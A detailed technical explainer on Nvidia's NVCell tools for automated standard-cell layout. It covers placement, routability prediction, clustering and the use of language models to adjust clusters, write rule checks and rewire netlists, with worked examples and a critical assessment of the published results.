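Somebody still has to supply the rules for each new process to NVCell's checker, Sticks, which is Nvidia's own program. This should be easier than writing conditions for a solver, because a checker only has to recognise a bad layout. A new process also brings new patterns of violation, so the agent may need retraining, though one flip-flop may again be enough. The 2020 paper describes the method as applicable to future technologies with unseen rules, but neither it nor the 2021 paper tests a trained agent on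 a second process. The program itself has since been used on newer processes, and the experiments in *TOPCELL* use NVCell 2 to route cells at 2nm.

Because NVCell does not use the equations, it cannot prove that no better layout exists or that a placement has no legal wiring, as some solvers can. If its router fails after G generations, the cell may be impossible to wire, or the search may have missed a solution. *Automation of Standard Cell Layout Generation and Design-Technology Co-optimization* (Kim, 2025), a tutorial from Seoul National University, compares eight tools and lists NVCell as not guaranteeing an optimal result, either for placement alone or for placement and routing together.

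### A second way to place transistors

Annealing can take more than an hour on a complicated cell, and the routability predictor makes it slower. Ren and colleagues therefore built a second placer, which uses reinforcement learning instead. It fills the cell from left to right. At each step, it chooses a PMOS and an NMOS transistor for the next column, and which pin comes next. Any of these can be a dummy, which leaves the slot empty.

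A placer that builds the cell in one pass would place the NAND in two steps. If it paired P1 with N2 in the first step, inputs A and B would share a column, where a single gate strip can't serve both, and the placement would score poorly. Annealing could correct this mistake with a later swap, but a one-pass placer can't.

The placer represents the netlist as a graph. Each transistor and pin is a node, and an edge joins any two that share a net. A node carries data such as the transistor's type, its number of fins and whether the placer has already used it. An edge records the kind of connection, such as gate to source. A graph neural network then updates the list of numbers, h, that describes each node:

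hᵢ′ = Θhᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼ · m(eᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over the nodes j connected to node i, and eᵢⱼ describes the connection. Θ and m are small trained networks. The new numbers for a transistor therefore depend on both the transistor and its neighbours in the circuit.

To choose the next pair, the program multiplies the numbers of each unplaced node by those of the transistors it has just placed, entry by entry, and turns the products into probabilities. Ren and colleagues reason that the next pair should be closely related to the last one. For example, transistors that share a net can often share diffusion. The reward is the negative of the annealing score, so both placers optimize the same measure.

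The researchers first trained this placer on placements that annealing had produced for 90% of the library's cells, and tested it on the other 10%. They then tried training it further with PPO on each individual cell.

| Version of the placer | Cells with the same width as under annealing | Average increase in width |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other cells only | 84% | 1.3% |
| Retrained on each cell | 91% | 0.6% |

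The first version takes seconds per cell. Ren and colleagues give no time for the retraining, which must run separately for every cell and could cancel much of the time saved. The first stage also appears to rely more on imitating annealing than on trial and error, although the paper doesn't describe it in detail. If so, reinforcement learning contributed most to the rise from 84% to 91%, or about seven cells in a test set of roughly 100.

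For a finished library, the extra width may outweigh the time saved. Nvidia lays out a cell once for each process, but a chip contains many copies of it. Nvidia's GA100 processor has 1.7 billion standard cells, according to *Novel Transformer Model Based Clustering Method for Standard Cell Design Automation* (Ho, Chandna and colleagues, 2024). An hour of computing is worthwhile if it removes a column from a commonly used cell. The fast placer makes more sense for experiments, such as comparing several cell architectures before choosing one.

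### Is NVCell "based on reinforcement learning"?

In 2026 Dally called NVCell "a program based on reinforcement learning", according to PC Gamer, and Tom's Hardware shortened this to "a reinforcement learning system". The 2021 design is more of a mixture:

| Job | Method | Uses reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Place transistors and pins | Simulated annealing | No |
| Place them faster (alternative) | Graph neural network | Yes, after training on annealing's results |
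| Estimate routability | Line count, then a convolutional network | No |
| Draw the first wires | Maze router | No |
| Combine and select wirings | Genetic algorithm | No |
| Fix violations on M1 | Convolutional network | Yes |
| Check the layout and convert it for the factory | Sticks | No |

Ren, first author of the NVCell papers, classifies the router in much the same way in *Embracing Machine Learning in EDA* (2022). Ren distinguishes programs that learn a whole task, programs that learn to choose the settings of a conventional algorithm, and programs in which machine learning works alongside a conventional algorithm, and places NVCell's router in the third group. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* also describes the genetic algorithm and the reinforcement learning agent working together, but it doesn't mention the annealing.

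Dally went further in an earlier talk, which PC Gamer reported in its article on "better than human design". He said Nvidia uses reinforcement learning "to place the transistors" and then, "more importantly", to fix the design rule errors. The 2021 paper supports the first statement only for the alternative placer, which is missing from later descriptions of the program. The slides on NVCell 2 mention only annealing for placement, and the diagram that Ho and colleagues showed in 2024 has an annealing placer followed by a genetic router, with reinforcement learning to fix violations. These later versions, then, used reinforcement learning only to fix design rule errors. Nvidia may have used it more widely in the version Dally described in 2026.

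That one job could still be essential, since a cell with a single violation is useless. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 paper reports how many cells the router would finish without the agent, so the agent's importance remains unclear. The papers do allow a rough estimate of how much the routability predictor, which the 2020 version lacked, contributed. Between the two papers, the share of single-row cells with clean layouts rose from just over 75% to over 92%. If both papers used the same library, the predictor's 9.5% would account for more than half of that gain. The predictor learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning.

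## How did later versions handle cells that could not be wired?

The first NVCell failed to finish 94 cells of a 5nm library, and Nvidia's researchers used those cells to test later versions. Ho and colleagues, who presented NVCell 2 in 2023, count 57 flip-flops, 21 combinational cells (circuits without memory, such as the NAND) and 15 latches, which add up to 93, one fewer than the stated total. The cells range in size from 14 to 114 transistors.

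The researchers chose these cells because the first version had trouble with them, so its score of zero clean layouts was almost guaranteed. The 94 seem to be exactly the cells on which it had failed. In slides from 2024, Ho and colleagues reported that the first version produced clean layouts for 91.2% of the library's 1,078 cells, which leaves 94 or 95. Nvidia's papers differ on how close it came with the 94. According to the 2023 paper, its router connected every net in 14 of them, but always with violations. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it could not wire any of them.

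### Counting the contacts

The first version evaluated a placement mainly by counting the nets that pass over each column. That count leaves out the contacts underneath. A terminal that needs a wire must have a contact up to M0, the lowest metal layer in this process, and the metal above the contact takes up part of a track. When many contacts are close together, the router can run out of room for them even when the net count is acceptable.

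NVCell 2 therefore slides a window a few columns wide along the cell and calculates a pin density at each position:

pin density = contacts needed in the window + nets that only cross it

Some terminals need no contact. Power and ground connect to the rails, and a net like X in the NAND is complete once its two transistors share diffusion. If the PMOS and NMOS regions in a column are on the same net, one contact serves both.

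Ho and colleagues work through two windows in a cell with 26 transistors:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nets that need a contact | I0, I1, I3, S0, NET010, NET035 | I0, I1, I3, NET010, NET015, NET017 |
| Nets that only cross | None | S0, NET035 |
| Pin density | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

S0 and NET035 have contacts in window 1, so they count as contacts there, not crossings. They have no contacts in window 2, but their wires still need room to get past the other six nets.

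The window's width depends on the process's rules for contacts and for the gaps between wire ends on M0. The program can also give extra weight to some nets, such as those at a split gate, where the PMOS and NMOS transistors in a column have different gate signals and can't share a strip.

The program can score a whole cell by the highest density, the average, or the average of the few densest windows. For the two windows above, the highest is 8 and the average is 7. Most wiring failures happen near the densest windows, so a placement that spreads the contacts more evenly is usually easier to wire. With this measure added to the annealing score, the program produced clean layouts for 26 of the 94 cells.

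### Predicting where the wiring will fail

Pin density describes one window at a time, but a crowded area also makes neighbouring areas harder to route, and a long net may have to pass through several crowded areas. NVCell 2 accounts for these effects with a graph neural network called the lattice graph routability model.

The network's input is a graph arranged like the cell. Some nodes form a grid, with the gate, source and drain terminals placed where they are in the cell. Others represent the positions on M1, the layer above M0, where pins can go, and the rest represent nets. Edges connect neighbouring grid points, and each net to its terminals and to every grid point in the rectangle it spans.

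The graph depends on both the placement and the netlist, because diffusion sharing reduces the number of terminals the router has to connect.

For each column, the network predicts how full the horizontal tracks will be and how likely a net is to go unconnected there. Ho and colleagues call the second prediction "routability probability", which is confusing because a higher value means a net is more likely to go unconnected.

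The training data for that prediction come from the router's own failures. The researchers marked the columns where it had left a net or terminal unconnected, then spread each failure to the columns around it:

Pₖ = rₖ × Σᵢ e^(−(k − uᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here the uᵢ are the columns with a failure, k is any column of the cell, and σ sets how far a failure's effect spreads. The columns in this formula are half a gate column wide. rₖ is the share of the usable horizontal tracks at column k that wires occupy. Suppose the only failure is at column 10, σ is 1, and wires fill four of the five tracks at columns 11 and 12. Column 11 then gets 0.8 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.49, and column 12 gets about 0.11. A column with no wires would get zero, however close it was to the failure. A final smoothing step removes sharp jumps between columns.

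The program then reduces the predictions to one number for the cell. It multiplies the chance of failure in each column by the pin density, which measures how hard the terminals are to reach, and separately by the congestion, which measures how hard the column is to cross. For each product, it averages the K worst columns, and it adds the two averages together. Here is an invented cell with four columns:

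| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin density | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Predicted congestion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Predicted chance of failure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Density × chance | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Congestion × chance | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

If K is 2, the averages are 3.7 and about 0.4, so the predicted difficulty is 4.1. Both averages use columns 2 and 3, the two worst in both products. Averaging over every column would hide a bad spot in the middle of a long cell with easy ends.

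The placer now minimises a sum with four weights:

score = w₁ × cell width + w₂ × estimated wire length + w₃ × pin density + w₄ × predicted difficulty

If w₁ is 4, w₄ is 2 and nothing else changes, an extra column is worth adding when it lowers the predicted difficulty by more than 2. Most cells in the library are easy to wire, and their predicted difficulty is so low that the placer still mainly minimises width and wire length.

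To check the scores, the researchers routed 2,240 placements and compared the results with the predictions. Among placements that the router could not finish, the predicted difficulty had a correlation of 0.85 with the extent of the failure, compared with 0.84 for pin density alone. Although the neural network barely improved the correlation, adding it raised the number of clean layouts from 26 to 60. The correlation may be a poor guide to the network's usefulness because annealing compares placements of the same cell that differ by one swap or flip, and a slightly better score can decide many of those comparisons.

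### Letting the router choose the pins

In the first NVCell, the placer fixed the position of every pin before any wires existed. If a pin landed in an awkward spot, the router had to reach it anyway. NVCell 2 leaves the choice to the router, using a small change to the routing grid that Ho and colleagues set out step by step in their 2023 slides:

1. Create an imaginary point for each net that needs a pin.
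2. Link every permitted pin position on M1 to that point.
3. Add the point to the list of terminals that the net has to connect.
4. Run the maze router as usual.

To reach the imaginary point, the router has to bring the net up to M1, and the metal it draws there becomes the pin. The links run only towards the imaginary point, so the router cannot use it as a shortcut between two distant positions. In the NAND, the pin for input A could then be at any position on M1 that the router can reach from the gate, so it no longer has to block another wire.

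Ho and colleagues added the three changes one after another and counted the results on the 94 cells:

| Version | Routable cells | Clean layouts |
|---|---|---|
| First NVCell | 14 | 0 |
| With pin density | 50 | 26 |
| With the lattice graph model as well | 87 | 60 |
| With pins chosen by the router as well | 93 | 82 |

The last change, the pin method, made only six more cells routable but gave 22 more clean layouts. It therefore helped mostly with design rules, in cells the router could already connect. The researchers tried the changes only in this order, so the table doesn't show what the pin method would have achieved by itself.

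After all three changes, one cell still had unconnected nets and 11 had violations. Ho and colleagues report clean layouts for 98.9% of the whole library. Twelve failures among 1,078 cells come to 1.1%, so these 12 are probably the only cells that NVCell 2 could not finish. If so, it could still lay out every cell that the first version could.

### Finding the right weights

Raising the weights for pin density and predicted difficulty makes a cell easier to wire but may make it wider, while raising the weight for width can make the cell impossible to wire. No single setting of the four weights is likely to suit both a 14-transistor gate and a 114-transistor flip-flop.

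NVCell 2 searches for good settings with multi-objective BOHB, varying the weights for width, pin density and predicted difficulty. In this method, Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to predict which settings are worth trying next, and Hyperband decides how much computing time each setting gets. Each trial places the transistors, routes the wires and fixes violations.

The trials produce layouts that differ in width, violations and total wire length. The program keeps the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those that no other layout matches or beats on every measure. For one flip-flop, the researchers chose a layout 38 columns wide with no violations and a total wire length of 412. A 37-column layout with one violation would also be Pareto-optimal, because it is narrower, but no factory could make it. Ho and colleagues therefore let the user rank the measures for cases where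 no layout is best on all of them. The search also made some of the 94 cells narrower, which matters for the comparison with hand-designed cells.

### Learning which transistors belong together

NVCell 2 ran its neural network after every change the annealing made, which slowed placement and made the method scale poorly to cells with hundreds of transistors. It also made some cells wider and their wires longer so that they could be routed. In 2024, Ho and colleagues replaced the lattice graph model with a method that prepares the search in advance. A network learns from clean layouts which transistors tend to sit together, and the program uses those patterns to divide a new cell's transistors into clusters. During placement, it penalizes arrangements that break up the clusters.

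The training set was 250 clean layouts from the 5nm library. The network is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, which compares every item in its input with every other item. Here the items are the transistors of one cell. The network scores each pair, v and u, as follows:

score(v, u) = (q_v · k_u) / √128 + b₁ + b₂

The lists of numbers q_v and k_u describe the two transistors. The correction b₁ depends on how many steps separate them in the netlist, and b₂ on whether they could share diffusion or line up in one column. The network learns both corrections during training. Without them, its input would be an unordered collection of transistors, and it would have to infer the circuit's structure from these lists alone.

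The network's output is a list of 128 numbers, y, for each transistor. Training pushes the lists of transistors that are neighbours in a clean layout to become similar, and those of randomly chosen pairs to become different. For a transistor v, a neighbour u and a random transistor k, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(y_v · y_u) − log σ(−y_v · y_k)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the product for two neighbours is 2, σ is 0.88 and the first term is only 0.13. If the product is −2, the term rises to 2.13, and training changes the network to bring the two lists closer together. Ho and colleagues call this unsupervised learning because nobody labels the clusters, but it does need finished layouts.

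### From preferences to clusters

Transistors that were neighbours in one cell may have different connections in another, so the program combines the network's preferences with the new cell's own netlist. It does this with personalised PageRank, a variant of the method that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. The program follows an imaginary walker who moves from transistor to transistor. At each step, the walker either follows a connection in the netlist, with probability c, or jumps to a transistor that the network prefers as a companion for the starting one. The updated probabilities of finding the walker at each transistor are

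p′ = c × Bp + (1 − c) × s

Here p holds the current probabilities, s holds the network's preferences, and B holds the chances of moving along each connection. B has larger weights for connections that allow diffusion sharing or let two transistors line up in a column.

Take an invented circuit with three transistors, and start from transistor 1. Its connection to transistor 2 allows diffusion sharing and has a weight of 2, while its connection to transistor 3 has a weight of 1. The walker therefore goes from 1 to 2 with probability 2/3 and from 1 to 3 with probability 1/3. From 2 or 3, the only connection leads back to 1. With c at 0.5 and preferences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the program calculates:

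| Transistor | Network's preference | After following the netlist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Repeating the step gives the same combined values, so the calculation is finished. Transistor 2's value has risen slightly and transistor 3's has fallen because transistor 2 can share diffusion with transistor 1. In the experiments, c averaged 0.52, which gives the netlist and the learned preferences about equal influence.

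The program repeats this for every transistor, then uses DBSCAN, a standard algorithm, to cluster transistors with similar results. DBSCAN finds dense groups of points without requiring the number of groups in advance.

Ho and colleagues compared the clusters with the positions of the transistors in clean layouts. They measured the match with the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to members of the same cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and well separated.

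| Basis for the clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Netlist walk alone | 0.22 |
| Transformer's preferences alone | 0.42 |
| Netlist walk with a simpler graph network | 0.37 |
| Netlist walk with the transformer | 0.63 |

The combination clearly beats either part alone. But the researchers calculated these scores on the same 250 cells they used for training, so they don't measure how good the clusters are for a new cell.

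### What does it cost to break up a cluster?

For each cluster, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its transistors and counts the outsiders inside it. In the example that Ho and colleagues give, the rectangle around cluster 1 also contains two transistors from cluster 2 and one from cluster 3, so its cost, C₁, is 3. The following placement, in which each number is a transistor's cluster, has the same count:

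| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOS | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| NMOS | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Cluster 1 spans columns 2 to 4 and includes three outsiders. Cluster 2 spans columns 1 to 3 and includes two, and cluster 3 spans columns 4 and 5 and includes one, for a total of 6. Swapping columns 2 and 3 brings the clusters' members closer together and reduces the counts to 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2.

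The placer adds the total to its score:

score = w₁ × cell width + w₂ × total wire length + w₃ × (C₁ + C₂ + …)

With w₃ at 0.5, the swap would improve the score by 2. The placer can still split a cluster if doing so saves enough width or wire, so a bad cluster won't necessarily spoil the layout. Ho and colleagues write that the placer also uses pin density, although their printed formula omits it. Counting outsiders takes far less computing than running a neural network, and the new version was much faster on the largest cells.

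### Did it solve the 94 cells?

The 2024 version produced clean layouts for all 94 cells, 12 more than NVCell 2. However, its network had been trained on clean layouts of 59 of those cells, so only 35 were new to it. The 59 layouts must have come from NVCell 2 or from engineers, because the first NVCell had produced none of them. They gave the network examples of which transistors could sit together, though the placer and router still had to find a layout for each cell.

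The program finished all 35 unseen cells, which is better evidence. It also worked on cells larger than any it had learned from, since five of the 94 cells have more than 90 transistors and the largest in the training set has 84. But Ho and colleagues don't report how many of the 35 unseen cells NVCell 2 had already finished, so some or all of the 12 newly clean layouts may be of cells from the training set.

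The results for whole libraries are more convincing. The program finished all 1,078 cells of the 5nm library. The researchers then used the same network, without retraining it, on two sets of cells for a 3nm process, one with five routing tracks and one with four. According to their slides, it succeeded on all 938 cells of the first set and all 458 of the second. This test is closer to porting a library than the test on 94 cells, because the network was trained on the old process and used on the new one.

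The slides on the 3nm results sort the 938 cells into those narrower than, as wide as, and wider than the hand-designed ones, but the shares add up to only 97.5%. The slides don't account for the remaining cells, roughly 23, which may have had no hand-designed counterpart.

The wiring problem returned at 2nm. In June 2024, three months after the clustering paper, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* reported that it was still difficult to automatically produce competitive, routable layouts for complex flip-flops and latches. To address this, Ho and Ren had a language model adjust the clusters.

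### Is there an NVCell 3?

Nvidia has published no paper, talk or patent on a program called NVCell 3. The only public hint of one is Dally's remark, transcribed by PC Gamer, that the company was up to "NVCell 2 or 3". The clustering version of 2024 is the third published design, but its paper doesn't number it. Dally may have meant that version or a later, unpublished one.

The researchers' publication lists support this. Haoxing (Mark) Ren's NVIDIA Research page includes work from 2026, but nothing on standard cell layout after the language model paper. The NVIDIA Research page for Chia-Tung (Mark) Ho, NVCell 2's lead author, also lists nothing later on the subject.

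Nvidia applied for a patent on the older design in June 2023, and the application was still active in 2026. Prosecution Insights' *PIN DENSITY-BASED CONGESTION ESTIMATION FOR ROUTABILITY-DRIVEN STANDARD CELL SYNTHESIS* reproduces the examiner's response from March 2026. The examiner rejected the claims on the lattice graph model as an abstract idea, but found the claims on measuring pin density with a moving window allowable apart from a small correction to the wording.

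A more serious gap in the public record concerns multi-row cells, which spread their transistors over two or more rows and so give the placer many more arrangements to consider. Hougardy, Klotz and colleagues, in *Optimal Transistor-Level Layout of Single- and Multi-Row Cells for 2nm and Beyond*, write that designers now often build cells this way. Ho and colleagues listed taller cells as future work in 2023, and the 5nm library results from both 2023 and 2024 cover only single-row cells. If Nvidia's library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells includes multi-row ones, either the current NVCell can lay them out, which no paper describes, or people still lay them out another way.

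Nvidia has not published a version that does the whole layout on a GPU. Both NVCell 2 and the clustering version ran on servers with several Intel Xeon processors, and NVCell 2 used up to 20 threads. NVIDIA Research's *Design Automation Research Group* lists GPU-accelerated design tools as one of the group's main interests, and the group's recent papers cover GPU programs for simulating circuits and choosing gate sizes, but not for cell layout. The program that Dally said runs overnight on one GPU therefore differs from the published versions at least in its hardware.

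## What do language models add?

NVCell's clustering network learns from clean layouts, and a company has few of those when it starts on a new process. Nvidia therefore tried large language models on the 2nm cells that NVCell still failed on. These models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. They already contain some knowledge of circuits and need no layouts from the new process.

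### Too few layouts to learn from

Ho and Ren had 124 clean layouts at 2nm and 512 at 5nm when they wrote *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* in June 2024. They explain that even choosing layouts for training is difficult. Cells that are hard to wire usually end up wide, so a network that learns from them may waste width. Training on compact layouts can make the wiring harder.

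One remedy is to reuse a network from the older process. Ho and Ren trained one clustering network on the 124 layouts at 2nm and another on the 512 at 5nm, then used each on 17 cells at 2nm that neither had trained on. All 17 were flip-flops or similar cells with memory, and they had 32 to 60 transistors. The 2nm network led to clean layouts for 13 of them, and the 5nm network for 16. The 13 cells that both finished had the same total width, 332 columns, with either network. The old layouts were at least as useful as the new ones, probably because there were four times as many. This agrees with the earlier result at 3nm, where Ho and colleagues reused their 5nm network without retraining.

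Old data also helps predict a cell's properties. *From Layout to Physics* (2026) describes a model that transfers between open libraries for a 180nm and a 130nm process. With 32 labelled examples from the 130nm library, it predicted power as well as a model trained on 92 examples from that library alone. The shortage is real, but less serious than one would expect from the figure of 124.

### GPT-3.5 chooses the clusters

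Even with the better network, one of the 17 cells had no clean layout, and several were wider than they needed to be. An experienced designer would look at such a layout, see which transistors should be closer together and try again. Ho and Ren gave this job to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, without training it further. The procedure has five steps:

1. A designer supplies a first layout and the clusters that NVCell used to make it.
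2. A program turns them into text. It lists each transistor's connections and position, the current clusters, and any nets that the router failed to connect. It also adds advice from experienced designers.
3. GPT-3.5 writes a short piece of reasoning, calls a software tool and receives the result. It can repeat this up to 15 times.
4. GPT-3.5 proposes new clusters, and NVCell makes a layout from them.
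5. If the layout is still too wide or has unconnected nets, the designer can start again from it.

The loop in step 3 is called ReAct, short for "reason and act". Its tools can find all the transistors on a given net, score a set of clusters, save a new cluster and return to the best set so far. In one example, GPT-3.5 began by finding the transistors on a net called NET027, which had many connections and lay next to a break in the diffusion. Grouping those transistors might remove the break and save a column.

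Running NVCell after every change would take too long, so the scoring tool uses a quick estimate, in which higher is better:

cluster score = sum over all clusters of (D + G) / T

D is the number of possible diffusion shares in the cluster. To find it, the tool counts how often each net appears at the sources and drains of the PMOS transistors, halves the count and rounds down, then does the same for the NMOS transistors. G is the number of PMOS and NMOS pairs that could share a gate strip, and T is the number of transistors in the cluster. There are several ways to cluster the NAND:

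| Clusters | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All four transistors together | (3 + 2) / 4 | 1.25 |
| P1 with N1, and P2 with N2 | (0 + 1) / 2 + (0 + 1) / 2 | 1.00 |
| P1 with P2, and N1 with N2 | (2 + 0) / 2 + (1 + 0) / 2 | 1.50 |

The estimate is crude. It counts shares on both VDD and Y between P1 and P2, although two neighbours can share only one region. It also gives the best score to the clusters in the last row, although those clusters don't favour placing P1 above N1. The formula doesn't measure whether the router can wire the result.

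Ho and Ren also tried simulated annealing with the same score, and it left fewer clean layouts than there had been at the start:

| Clean layouts, out of 17 | Clusters from the 2nm network | Clusters from the 5nm network |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 13 | 16 |
| After annealing | 10 | 13 |
| After GPT-3.5 | 17 | 17 |

With GPT-3.5, the share of clean layouts rose from 76.5% to 100% for the 2nm network's clusters. Among cells that could be compared, width fell by an average of 4.5% from the 2nm network's layouts and 4.8% from the 5nm network's. Six of the 13 comparable cells from the 2nm network stayed the same width, while two others, which shrank from 33 columns to 27 and from 42 to 35, account for about 60% of the average saving. The 27-column layout was still one column wider than the one the 5nm network had produced without GPT-3.5.

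The paper's abstract combines the best figures from the two comparisons. The largest width saving, 19.4%, is relative to the 5nm network, but the 23.5-point gain in clean layouts is relative to the 2nm one. Compared with the 5nm network, GPT-3.5 added one clean layout.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the language model. GPT-3.5 had ten runs per cell, as well as the full layout and the designers' advice, while the paper gives no number of runs for annealing. Annealing used the failed nets and diffusion breaks only to pick the nets involved more often, and it accepted or rejected each change by the score alone. A fairer test would have let annealing use a score that included a measure of routability, such as the pin density from NVCell 2.

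### GPT-4o writes the rule checks

Engineers also have to rewrite NVCell's rule checker for each new process, which usually takes several weeks. The program needs a fast checker because it tests so many wirings. For a cell with 22 transistors, its own checker takes 0.05 seconds, whereas a commercial one takes 215 seconds, according to *DRC-Coder* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

DRC-Coder does this with two copies of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can also process images. One copy interprets the factory's description of a rule, which is often a terse line of text and a drawing. The other writes a short Python program to check layouts against the rule. A tool then runs the program on 207 layouts and compares the results with the commercial checker's. If they differ, the tool returns the errors and the two copies revise the program.

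The comparison matters because the written rules may be incomplete. For example, the description of one rule gives a minimum gap between wires on M0 but omits the gap that the commercial checker also requires between the wires and the edge of the cell.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on seven rules for a process below 3nm, which were all the rules that NVCell's router considers. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the program finds:

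F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 would score about 0.62. A single request to GPT-4o averaged 0.631. DRC-Coder scored 1.000 on every rule and took an average of three and a half minutes per rule.

The researchers measured the perfect score on the same 207 layouts that DRC-Coder used to correct the programs, so it doesn't show that the programs work on new layouts. As long as engineers still run the commercial checker on the finished cells, the main harm from errors would probably be lost time. DRC-Coder also can't start until a commercial checker for the new process exists.

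### TOPCELL changes the netlist

The clustering method did not change the netlist, although a circuit can have several netlists with the same logic. In the NAND, N1 and N2 can swap places in the chain without affecting the output. In larger cells, the order can determine whether neighbouring transistors can share diffusion. *TOPCELL*, the April 2026 study from the University of Maryland with co-authors at Nvidia, shows a five-input cell in which one such swap removes an idle gate and makes the cell narrower.

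The number of possible netlists doubles with every net that allows a swap, so ten such nets give 1,024 netlists. SO3-Cell, an academic tool that searches them exhaustively, took almost ten hours on one 12-transistor cell.

The program in the study, also called TOPCELL, has a language model choose one net, known as the pivot. A fixed algorithm then does the rewiring:

1. Check that the pivot connects to the sources or drains of only one kind of transistor. If it doesn't, have the model choose again.
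2. Find the nearest nets on either side of the pivot where the branches of the circuit meet. These are the limits of the swap.
3. Exchange the parts of the circuit on the two sides of the pivot.

In the NAND, Y is not a valid pivot because it connects to both PMOS and NMOS transistors. X is valid, and choosing it changes the two NMOS lines of the netlist:

| Transistor | Gate | Source and drain before | Source and drain after |
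|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | A | X, Y | GND, X |
| N2 | B | GND, X | X, Y |

A bad choice of pivot may produce a bad layout, but it can't change what the cell computes. The researchers also simulated every netlist in their training data and found that all of them computed the right function.

### How TOPCELL learns to choose

To get training data, the researchers took all 256 logic functions of three inputs except the two whose output is constant. For each of the other 254, they made a netlist and up to 100 variants by swapping at different pivots. They then used NVCell 2 to lay out the resulting 7,918 netlists at 2nm. It could not route 2,039 of them, and the researchers used these to train and test the language model.

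Running NVCell 2 after every choice would make training too slow. The researchers therefore used the layout results to train a graph neural network that predicts whether a netlist is routable. Its score, s, should be positive for a routable netlist (y = 1) and negative for an unroutable one (y = −1). Training minimises

loss = max(0, 1 − y × s)

A routable netlist with a score of 0.3 has the right sign but still has a loss of 0.7, because the loss reaches zero only at a score of 1 or more. This widens the gap between the scores of good and bad netlists, which gives the language model a clearer reward.

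The language model learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning related to the PPO method in NVCell's router. For each unroutable netlist, the model proposes several pivots, the algorithm makes each swap and the graph network scores the results. The training program then compares each score, R, with the rest of its group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

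If four pivots score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the model more likely to choose the first two and less likely to choose the others. The group's average replaces PPO's estimate of the expected reward. The researchers trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training the larger version took about 17 hours on four GPUs.

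### How good are its choices?

The test used netlists that NVCell 2 had failed to route. Each language model chose a pivot, and NVCell 2 tried again with the new netlist, so the results don't depend on the graph network's predictions. The study compares TOPCELL with 18 untrained models, meaning models with no extra training for this task. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Cells that became routable |
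|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b (lowest) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (TOPCELL's starting point) | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (best untrained model) | 59.1% |
| TOPCELL, 3 billion parameters | 69.7% |
| TOPCELL, 7 billion parameters | 77.3% |

The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but nearly all its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 198. If that was the size, chance alone could explain most of the differences between the untrained models, but not TOPCELL's 18-point lead over the best of them.

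The untrained models may have done little better than chance. Their scores are close together, and an 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5. Perhaps almost any swap fixes about half of these cells. Choosing pivots at random would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

TOPCELL also lacks a comparison with a program that uses no language model. Such a program could use the graph network to score every possible single swap for a cell and pick the best. The researchers evidently made this calculation, because they used the best-scoring swap as the correct answer when they trained a model by imitation. That model reached only 57%. They don't report how many cells the best-scoring swaps would have rescued, so it is unclear whether TOPCELL needs a language model.

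The training functions are also a poor match for the cells that were hardest for NVCell to lay out. The functions have three inputs and no memory, whereas most of the 94 difficult cells at 5nm were flip-flops and latches. The researchers stopped at three inputs because there are 65,536 functions of four inputs, too many to lay out.

TOPCELL did work on some larger functions. The researchers put it into SO3-Cell in place of the exhaustive search and made ten 7nm cells with four to six inputs. Nine of the layouts had the same cost as those from the exhaustive search. The exception was OAI211_X1, where TOPCELL's cost was 85 and the exhaustive search's was 53 (lower is better). Yet TOPCELL matched the exhaustive search on AOI211_X1, which is the same circuit with the PMOS and NMOS arrangements swapped, so the model had apparently not learned that the two cells are mirror images.

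The study reports an average speedup of 86 times, including the time for layout. That average depends heavily on one cell with a speedup of 562 times; the median is about 17. For all ten cells together, the time fell from nearly 27 hours to 52 minutes, a factor of 31. The language model took less than two seconds per cell, and layout took the rest.

### Newer models can draw whole layouts

TOPCELL's comparison uses models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes general-purpose coding agents that took three mixed analog and digital circuits from a written specification to a checked layout in an open 130nm process, without human intervention.

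*ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models on turning the netlists of 40 circuits into complete layouts with ordinary chip design software. A layout scores zero if it fails any physical or functional check, and 100 if it meets every target for area and electrical performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average on the 21 public tasks, at 80.26, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the best on the 19 private ones, at 67.01.

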